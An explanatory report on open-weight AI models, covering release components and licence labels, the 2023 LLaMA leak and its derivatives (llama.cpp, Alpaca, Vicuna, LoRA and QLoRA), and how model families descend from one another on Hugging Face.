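# Open-weight and open-design AI: how it accumulates, and the risks of open release

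## What is released when an AI model is called open

In the loosest sense, an AI model is open when its developer publishes enough of it for other people to run it on their own computers. The main models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed. OpenAI and Anthropic control access to them, and users send text to a service and get text back. DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-5 are open, so people can download them, run them, alter them and share the altered copies. Very few developers publish everything, and releases described as open differ considerably in what they let outsiders do. The G7's digital ministers (2026) acknowledged in May 2026 that the meanings of both "open-weight" and "open source" AI are still disputed.

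### Weights, and how they become a product

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, a list of billions of numbers, or more than a trillion in the largest models. Two models with the same structure, or architecture, but different weights will behave differently.

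A model's weights start out random, and the developer adjusts them by training the model on text, which runs to trillions of tokens according to the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. At each step, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. This is zero for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for 1 in 2, and about 4.6 for 1 in 100. The program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After enough repetitions, the developer has a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant, since it may well follow a question with a list of further questions.

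Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers commonly begin by training the model to imitate examples of good answers. Then they have people, or another model, compare pairs of answers, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. For mathematics, programming and tool use, they let the model attempt tasks whose results a program can check, and reinforce whatever led to success. They also train the model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. All of this changes the weights produced in the first stage, so the downloaded file includes the trained refusals, and further training can change them like anything else in the file.

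The product adds software around the model, such as standing instructions, filters that scan requests and answers, a search tool, and records of who asked what. Someone who downloads the weights gets none of this software unless the developer publishes it separately. The NTIA notes that a developer can open a base model and keep the consumer service it builds on that model closed.

### The parts a developer can publish

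The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for governments, reproduces a Linux Foundation checklist of 17 components, including code, datasets, evaluation results and model documentation. A smaller number of these determine most of what an outsider can do with a model.

| Part | What it is | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers | Run the model without the developer, train it further, shrink it |
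| Inference code | The software that runs the model | Run it just as the developer does |
| Training code | The programs that prepare the data and carry out the training | Repeat or adapt the training, given data and hardware |
| Training data | The text, images or other material | Look for private, copyrighted or dangerous content; retrain on a different selection |
| Training recipe | A written account of the architecture, data mixture, stages and settings | Apply the same methods to another model |
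| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training | Study when an ability appeared; resume training from an earlier point |
| Licence | The legal terms | Use, change and redistribute the other parts lawfully, within its limits |

Some of these parts are harder to replace than others. The OECD points out that an outsider who has the weights and the architecture but no inference code can write some, or have a chatbot write it. Replacing the weights means paying to train the model again, even for someone who has all the code, and few organisations have the computing power to do that for an advanced model. Much of the argument about openness therefore concerns the weights.

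Licences range from permissive ones such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use, to ones that forbid particular uses or users. These restrictions have limited practical effect once the model file has been released. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a paper from a Brussels think tank, cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

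AI models range from fully closed to fully open. DeepMind kept its Chinchilla model entirely private. Slightly more open are models that customers can use only through a service. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as available through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The G7 ministers proposed four labels for models more open than these.

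The lowest label, "weights available", covers models that are free to download under a licence that restricts use. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking seems to belong here, since Epoch AI classes it as open with restricted use. "Open weights" means the weights and the code to run them are released under a licence without such restrictions. GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fit this label at least roughly. "Open source AI" adds the training code, and either the training data or a detailed description of whatever data the developer cannot share. The top label, "open source AI with open data", requires the full training data. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a Swiss public consortium disclosed this much for a national model, publishing its weights, data and training code. The OECD gives GPT-J, an older language model, as its example of a fully open one.

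The labels describe individual releases, and one company can make both open-weight and closed releases. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and two days later offered GPT-5 through its API without publishing the weights.

### Open weights, open design and open source

An open-weight model is a model whose weights anyone may download, even if its developer keeps everything else private. The term is now fairly standard. According to the OECD, these models made up about 55% of the foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt) offered commercially through cloud services in April 2025.

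"Open design" has no settled usage. The term appears in neither the G7's glossary nor the main definition of open-source AI, which both divide the same material into training code, data and information about data. It is a convenient name for publishing the architecture, training method and data recipe in enough detail for others to rebuild the model or reuse its methods. A developer can release a finished model's weights and say little about how it was made, or explain the method thoroughly and withhold the resulting weights. Outsiders who get only the weights have one particular model, while those who get only the design have to pay for their own training but can apply the method to any model they like, including a better one.

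"Open source" is the oldest and most demanding of the three terms. It comes from software, where since 1998 it has meant that anyone may read, change and redistribute the source code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, issued a definition for AI in 2024. Under it, people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without modifications. A licence that bans military or commercial use therefore doesn't meet the definition, but one that requires modified versions to be released under the same terms can.

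These freedoms mean little without the materials, so the definition also requires three things of the developer:

- The weights and other parameters, under approved terms.
- The complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data.
- "Data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the data, including data it cannot share: where it came from, and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list what is publicly available and what third parties supply, for a fee or not, and say where to get it.

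*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not require developers to release every dataset. The Open Source Initiative argues in its explanation of the definition that training data is not the equivalent of source code, because practitioners do not necessarily return to the data when they modify a trained model. This argument is right about modification but less convincing about study, because a person with only a description of the data can perhaps build a similar model but cannot check whether the original's training text included a given medical record or the answers to a test. Elsewhere, the initiative lists "all legally shareable data" among the things needed to modify a system, which sounds stricter than requiring developers to describe and list their data. The G7's separate label for open data is one way around this difficulty.

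Hardly any prominent developer meets the disputed standard. Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe the initiative asks for.

The OECD concluded that "open source" is misleading when applied to AI, and wrote its primer about "open-weight" models instead. It argues that "source code" has no single meaning for AI, since it could be the inference code, the training code or both, and a developer can release either without the other. It also argues that weights are not source code, because they are the result of running a training process on data rather than a set of instructions, and licences drafted for code do not directly apply to them. The OECD also objects to how developers have used the phrase. Some called their models open source merely because the weights were downloadable, even though the licence restricted what people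 could do with them. It names LLaMA and Llama 2 among the models whose labelling did not fit the software definition of open source. Calling a model "open-weight" is a narrower claim and easier to verify.

### What changes when the weights leave the developer

A company that hosts its model can watch how customers use it, refuse requests, close accounts, fix a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer do most of these things with copies that other people run.

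The release is permanent. A website can delete the file, but people who have already copied it can still share it by other means. The French company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another and no single party controls the distribution. The NTIA thinks legal takedown requests might have some effect on very large models, because the people who run them are more likely to depend on commercial data centres.

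Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer. This gives hospitals and banks a reason to want such models, but it also means the developer cannot see how people use the model or stop them from misusing it.

Anyone with a copy of the model can change it, mainly by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. This might teach the model a language that the original data barely covered, or the vocabulary of a law firm. Fine-tuning typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. It can also remove trained-in safeguards, and Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users weakened them by accident. Hosted models have similar problems, because users find prompts that get round refusals and some companies sell fine-tuning through their own services, but the company hosting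 the model can still step in.

Other changes need no new data. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run, by pruning, which removes some weights, or by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Quantizing a model with 100 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks it from 200 gigabytes to 50, usually with some loss of quality. A fine-tuned, merged or compressed model is a derivative of the original because its weights come from the original.

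In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can have a different architecture and need not contain any of the teacher's weights, so a closed model can serve as a teacher as long as its owner lets the student's developer collect enough outputs.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a release adds to what people could already do, for good or ill, depends partly on how capable open models are. The newest measurement is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite score designed to compare models over time. Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model and measures the lag in days. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level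 Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Part of such a figure is waiting time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. The method also leaves out models that closed laboratories have built but not yet released, so the lag behind the best existing model is probably larger.

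Other measures give similar lags. Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its capabilities index, and an average score gap of 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months. Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of open models, reported a lag of two to five months in its autumn review, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) by Reynolds and colleagues, according to the Chinese outlet Phoenix News (凤凰网) in *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

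An average of this kind hides how much the gap between open and closed models varies by test. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Phoenix News gives GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 69% each, against 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leader. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, and most of the open models under 10%. General indexes are also a poor guide to hacking ability in particular. The gap may also depend on whether developers can see the test questions in advance. An undated forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. If that difference still holds, the lag of three or four months in the current indexes is somewhat understated.

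## LLaMA in 2023: how one leaked model became a shared base

In 2019 OpenAI still published the weights of its language models, but it released GPT-2 in stages. It announced the model in February and released only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, and versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion later. The four releases took nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI said in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it went ahead partly because it had found minimal evidence of misuse so far. A developer can halt a staged release if the early stages go badly, but can't take back the versions already out.

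OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, its 2020 successor to GPT-2, private. That July, volunteers formed EleutherAI to build a public replica. They released GPT-Neo, then GPT-J with 6 billion weights, then GPT-NeoX-20B with 20 billion. The group's own history, *EleutherAI* (2022), describes each as the largest public English model of its type when it came out. The group never matched the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights.

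### What Meta released, and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) set out a noncommercial licence for research. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case.

Meta had designed the models to run on little compute. With a fixed training budget, a fairly large model trained on a moderate amount of text usually scores best. For heavy use, a smaller model trained for longer is better because each answer takes less compute. The guideline at the time suggested about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion weights. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion.

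The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth as many parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 47%, against 44% for GPT-3 and 34% for GPT-NeoX-20B. The largest LLaMA scored 63%, below the 69% of Google's closed PaLM.

LLaMA drew on the work of EleutherAI's volunteers. Touvron and colleagues used only publicly available text, including a set of books from the Pile, EleutherAI's training collection, and they credit its GPT-Neo model for the way their models keep track of word order. But the volunteers lacked computing power. The smallest LLaMA took about 82,000 hours of computing time on A100s, NVIDIA's data-centre graphics cards. The largest took about a million, or three weeks on 2,048 of them.

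On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking applications, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a BitTorrent download, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta did not deny the leak, and told Vice that its approach still balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). It also sent takedown requests, and one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline after Meta's copyright complaint, but the file was already circulating in several online communities. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that the leak would not make Meta give up open research.

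### Compressing LLaMA to fit a laptop

Meta's code for running LLaMA required NVIDIA hardware, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written llama.cpp, a replacement meant to run on a MacBook. In his original notes, quoted by Willison (2026), Gerganov wrote that it "was hacked in an evening" and might not work correctly. It did work, and by 11 March Willison (2023) had the smallest LLaMA running on a laptop.

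Gerganov made the model small enough by quantization, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program has to round the weights. A simple method divides them into small blocks and scales each block so that its largest absolute value becomes 7. It then rounds every scaled weight to a whole number between −7 and 7, and stores those numbers along with the block's scaling factor.

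Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.35. The scaling factor is 7 ÷ 0.35 = 20, so a weight of 0.12 becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2. When the model runs, the program divides by 20 and gets 0.10, close to the original. The blocks have to be small because one unusually large weight makes the other weights in its block much less precise. If the largest weight were 3.5, the factor would be 2, and 0.12 would become 0.24, which rounds to zero.

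The smallest LLaMA has 6.7 billion weights. They take up 13.5 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, including the scaling factors. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, Willison (2023) logged the next few days. On 11 March someone ran the model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, at 10 seconds per token. On 13 March someone else ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and a day later an older phone ran it at one second per token. Willison had not yet seen a good comparison of the compressed model's quality with the original's.

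### Alpaca and Vicuna

LLaMA was a base model, not an assistant. On 13 March a Stanford group published *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), which described a cheap way to turn it into one. The group took 175 instructions with answers that people had written for an earlier project, showed samples to text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, and had it produce 52,000 more for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on the generated examples took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100.

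Five of the students then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small and used short requests, and the judges had built Alpaca themselves. Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca often stated falsehoods, more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

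Taori and colleagues published Alpaca's data and recipe at once but asked Meta for guidance before releasing the weights. Alpaca was also restricted by LLaMA's licence, which ruled out commercial use, and by OpenAI's terms, which forbade using OpenAI's outputs to develop competing models. The public demonstration filtered content and watermarked its text so that it could be traced, but they acknowledged that people with the weights could get round both measures. They later shut the demonstration down, citing hosting costs and the inadequacy of the filter.

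A team from several universities followed with Vicuna on 30 March. They adapted Alpaca's training scripts for longer conversations and replaced its artificial examples with about 70,000 real ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training the 13-billion-parameter version took a day on eight A100s and cost about $300, partly because the team rented spare capacity at a discount. They released the weights and code for noncommercial use.

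LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) claimed "90%* ChatGPT quality" in its title, and the asterisk led to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The team had asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to score answers to 80 questions on a 10-point scale, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. They warned that Vicuna was weak at mathematics and reasoning, and that GPT-4 was not very good at grading answers in those areas.

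### LoRA and QLoRA: fine-tuning on one graphics card

Most people still couldn't fully fine-tune the larger LLaMA models, because training takes much more memory than running a model. For every weight it changes, the training program also stores the latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the requirement for the LLaMA model with 65 billion weights at more than 780 gigabytes, or 12 bytes per weight, only 2 of which hold the weight itself.

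Most of this cost disappears with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, had developed at Microsoft for GPT-3. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular grids of numbers, or matrices. A layer of the model multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a matrix W to get Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in W. LoRA freezes W and replaces it with W + BA, where B and A are two new, much thinner matrices. The layer now computes

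Wx + BAx

and training changes only B and A.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA has the same shape as W for any value of r. The user chooses a small r, which is called the rank. Training then adjusts r(d + k) numbers, while full fine-tuning would adjust d × k.

The smallest LLaMA has many 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, each with 16,777,216 numbers. With r = 8, B and A each have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, so training changes 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as in the full matrix. Most of the memory saving comes from not having to store corrections or averages for the frozen weights, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains.

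The drawback is that LoRA can only make some changes to W, because each of the 4,096 rows of BA is a mixture of the eight rows of A. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only changes of this kind, and their tests supported this. On GPT-3, whose matrices measure 12,288 on a side, a rank of one or two was enough.

LoRA starts with B set to all zeros, so BA is also zero and training begins from exactly the original model. After training, the user can add BA to W permanently, which leaves the model as fast as the original, or keep B and A in a separate file called an adapter. For GPT-3, with r = 4 and only some of the matrices adapted, the adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. Storing the full model and a hundred adapters would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35,000 for a hundred full copies.

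An adapter is useless without the model it modifies, so sharing adapters works best when many people already have the same base, as they did with LLaMA after the leak. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that people now share LoRA adapters for many models on public sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai.

LoRA still has to hold the frozen weights in memory, which takes 130 gigabytes at 16 bits for the largest LLaMA. In May 2023 Dettmers and colleagues introduced QLoRA, which reduces this by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits. Earlier attempts to train compressed models had failed because training makes changes much smaller than the steps between the 16 values that 4 bits can represent. QLoRA avoids this problem by never changing the compressed weights. It expands them to 16 bits for each calculation and applies the corrections only to B and A, which it keeps at 16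 bits.

QLoRA also improved the compression. A model's weights usually follow a bell curve, with most of them near zero, so if the levels are evenly spaced, few weights fall in the outer ones. QLoRA spaces its 16 levels so that each gets about the same number of weights. It also compresses the scaling factors, which saves about another 3 gigabytes on the largest model. Fine-tuning that model now took less than 48 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single professional graphics card. In the paper's tests, QLoRA matched ordinary fine-tuning as long as every layer had adapters.

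Dettmers and colleagues used the method to train more than 1,000 models. Training on about 9,000 examples produced a better chatbot than training on 450,000, so careful selection could make up for a lack of data. Their best model, Guanaco, took 24 hours to train on one GPU. GPT-4 again marked the answers, and Guanaco scored 99.3% of ChatGPT's total on Vicuna's questions. The researchers questioned this score themselves and concluded that the chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy.

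### How close the imitations came to ChatGPT

That same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested whether such models had really caught up with ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), they fine-tuned GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers, many of them from ShareGPT, the source of Vicuna's data. Paid raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern.

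But on tests with definite right answers, covering general knowledge, exam questions and programming, the models trained on broad conversations did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data did not help. The group also trained versions on 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of a test called Natural Questions, and those versions improved considerably on that test.

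| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

*Scores on Natural Questions. ChatGPT scored 31.*

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the imitations had learned ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation 81%. GPT-4 rated 98% of that imitation's answers as authoritative in tone, the same share as for ChatGPT. A rater who doesn't know the subject can easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one, and GPT-4 apparently did too. This makes the 92% and 99.3% figures less reliable, since both came from GPT-4's marking.

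The fine-tuned models still followed instructions much better than LLaMA did, and they produced less toxic text because they had learned from ChatGPT's outputs to decline some requests. The study covered only models of up to 13 billion weights, trained with a simple method on at most 150 million tokens of imitation data, so it does not rule out better results from a stronger base model or much more data. Scores rose steadily with the size of the base model. Gudibande and colleagues therefore advised the open-source community to concentrate on better base models, which cost more than $300 to train.

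### From Llama 2 to Muse

In July 2023 Meta published a better base, Llama 2, for commercial as well as research use, as *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) records. Companies could now build products on it without relying on a leaked file. The Vicuna team switched to Llama 2 within weeks for Vicuna 1.5, which PyPI, the main library of Python software, lists under August 2023. Meta later published the weights of Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025.

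Meta's newer models are called Muse, and the company now decides case by case whether to publish them. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that runs on a single consumer graphics card. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that Muse Glimmer came under Apache 2.0, a much freer licence than any LLaMA had in 2023. In October Meta launched its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as closed models. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder is to stay proprietary.

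A few days after that launch, on 15 October, Meta published the weights of a weaker but still large model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. Meta advertises that it runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. That is enough for the weights at 8 bits each but not at 16, so they must still be quantized. llama.cpp is among the programs that can run the model.

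Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release, but fine-tuning can undo that training. The model card recommends adding further safeguards. In the newsletter *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks the model is probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which was no longer Meta's latest. He ranked it behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 but well ahead of any earlier American open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo had overtaken it by early December.

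The licence is much stricter than Muse Glimmer's. Products must display "Built with Muse", users must accept a list of forbidden uses, and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement to deploy the model. The terms also cover derivatives and the model's outputs, so it is legally uncertain whether developers could train on those outputs, as the Alpaca group did with OpenAI's. Lambert expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. He still considers the terms an unnecessary risk for Meta, because Western open-weight models tend to attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, and a complicated licence could put some of those users off.

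## Hugging Face: how millions of models descend from one another

Developers who fine-tune, compress or merge an open-weight model usually publish the result on the Hugging Face Hub. The site started in 2019 as a place to download two early language models, BERT and GPT-2 (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence*). By late November 2026 it held more than 3 million public models, a million datasets and 1.5 million small web applications, according to a Phoenix News (凤凰网) summary of the autumn review by Reynolds and colleagues.

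Each model has a repository that holds its weights, a documentation page called the model card, and metadata such as the licence, the languages and the task. One metadata field lets the uploader name the model they started from. A tag on the new model then records whether it is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge. Anyone can follow these tags from parent to parent back to a base model.

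Most of the models are rarely downloaded. According to figures from Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, cited by 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Among models of known size, those with under a billion weights received 83% of downloads, and those with over 100 billion received 1%.

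### The shape of a family

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the metadata of all 1.86 million models then on the Hub to draw family trees from their parent tags. IBM's Granite 3.1 has a medium-sized tree, with 146 derivatives over five generations. Of the base model's 18 direct children, 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized copies. Only two, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. Quantized copies and adapters rarely have descendants anywhere on the Hub, presumably because people make them to run rather than to build on.

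The trees vary greatly in size, and the ten largest grew slowly, then fast, then slowly again. The image generator FLUX.1-dev had the most direct children. The method understates how far some families extend because it treats each size of a model as a separate ancestor. For example, the versions of Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion weights start two unrelated trees, although Alibaba made both.

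To measure family resemblance, Laufer and colleagues compared the words in different models' metadata, giving rare words more weight. Relatives resembled each other more than random pairs did, and siblings resembled each other even more than they resembled their parent. If fine-tuners made random changes, siblings would resemble their parent more than each other, because each would change in a different way. Fine-tuners must therefore tend to make the same changes. The comparison covers only uploaders' descriptions of their models, not the weights, so tools that fill in the same tags automatically may explain part of the effect.

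Out of about 320,000 parent-child pairs, 15% had different licences, and the child's was usually looser. Google's Gemma licence bans some uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement. Yet when a Gemma derivative carried a different licence, it was most often the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT. Laufer and colleagues note that this may breach the parent's licence, and they infer that developers care more about openness than about the risk of enforcement. Someone who finds such a derivative sees only the permissive licence and may not know about the original restrictions.

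Derivatives also list fewer languages than their parents, and the languages that remain are overwhelmingly English. The tags probably exaggerate the loss, since a model may still know French even if its uploader leaves French off the list. Model cards get shorter too. A parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards that contain the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Users can therefore learn less from a model's own page the further the model is from its base.

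### Who makes the models people download

Anyone can upload a model, so the number of models is a poor measure of use. Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, studied the company's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

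Old models still distorted the results. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically fetches a small, outdated model as part of its own software tests, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything. To reduce this problem, the researchers counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. (Hugging Face's 83% figure for small models covers downloads of any age, so automatic fetching probably inflates it.)

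Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of Hugging Face downloads. Their share fell sharply after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, when thousands of hobbyists began publishing adapters for particular artistic styles. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%, the first time China had led. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together had 14%.

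Individuals with no listed affiliation had a larger share than either country, at 34%, and international or online groups had 24%. Many of these groups don't train models from scratch. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, had over 22% of the year's downloads, mainly of other developers' models that they had converted into formats that run well on ordinary computers. The national figures seem to credit these downloads to the group that converted the model, so they understate how much people rely on the original developers, including Chinese ones.

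Other published shares are very different. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives China 44.2% and the US 27.9%, and attributes these figures to the same project. Its table shows 2.7 billion downloads for China alone, more than the 2.2 billion in the paper's whole dataset, so the table must use a looser count. China leads in both counts, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

For more detail, Longpre and colleagues paid annotators to record how developers had made each week's 200 most downloaded models, 2,875 in all.

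| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models from companies | 69% | 37% |
| Models from unaffiliated individuals | 17% | 39% |
| Training data disclosed and available | 79% | 40% |
| Training data not disclosed | 10% | 43% |
| Quantized models | 0% | 12% |

In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded models with undisclosed training data more often than models with available training data. The researchers suggest that developers have more reason to keep information private as models become larger and more valuable. Most derivatives inherit what their base model learned, so if the base model's training data is undisclosed, a fine-tuner who fully documents their own small dataset still can't tell users what the rest contained.

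### Qwen's lead in 2026

Hugging Face's 2026 reports show that Alibaba's Qwen family has far more derivatives than any other. In the summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen had 151,448 and Google's models had 82,506. Qwen had gained roughly 180–210 a day since January, and by the autumn review it had more than 170,000, according to Phoenix News. Alibaba claimed over 300,000 in August, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's figure is probably too low because it leaves out derivatives that people publish elsewhere or upload without naming a parent, but Alibaba has an obvious interest in reporting a high one.

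According to 华尔街见闻's report on the summer review, most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that US organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese models. NVIDIA and AMD each uploaded more than 200 new models in that time, many of them tuned for the company's own chips.

Both people and AI agents now upload to the Hub. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven new repositories.

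### Merging

A fine-tune has one parent. Merging produces a model with several, and needs no training at all, only arithmetic on the weights. The method works best when the parents are fine-tunes of the same base model. Call the base weights B and the weights of the fine-tunes W₁, W₂ and so on. The difference W₁ − B is what the first fine-tune changed. Merging adds these differences back to the base, each multiplied by a number λ that sets its strength:

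merged = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B) + …

Take a model with only three weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned on French | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned on medicine | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| Merged, both λ = 1 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.10 |

The French fine-tune changed the first weight by +0.10, and the medical one changed the second by −0.10. The merged model keeps both changes in full. On the third weight, the fine-tunes made opposite changes of +0.04 and −0.04, which cancel out, so the merged model loses both. With both λs at 0.5, the merged weights would be 0.55, −0.25 and 0.10.

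Real fine-tunes mostly resemble the first two columns. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) explains that their changes are small and point in nearly unrelated directions, which limits how much they interfere with each other. Two popular refinements, TIES and DARE, try to reduce the remaining interference. For each weight, TIES decides whether the change should be positive or negative and ignores fine-tunes that disagree. DARE drops a random selection of the changes.

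Merging has many enthusiasts and its own software, but merged models made up only 3.8% of downloads in 2023 and 1.3% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. Despite their small share, merged models complicate the records, because each merge joins branches, or even whole families, that were separate. Laufer and colleagues left merges out when they measured resemblance, so that each family remained a tree in which no model has more than one parent.

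### Missing and false parents

All of these family trees are built from what uploaders declare. The parent field is optional, and Hugging Face does not verify it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier survey of the Hub by Horwitz and colleagues, which found that more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Some of those are base models, which have no parent, but many were derived from other models.

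Sometimes the omission is deliberate. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers might hide that they built on someone else's model, or claim a successful model as a descendant of their own to gain credit. In July 2025 an anonymous group alleged that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had measured how widely the weights vary in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the allegation. The group's analysis then went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it.

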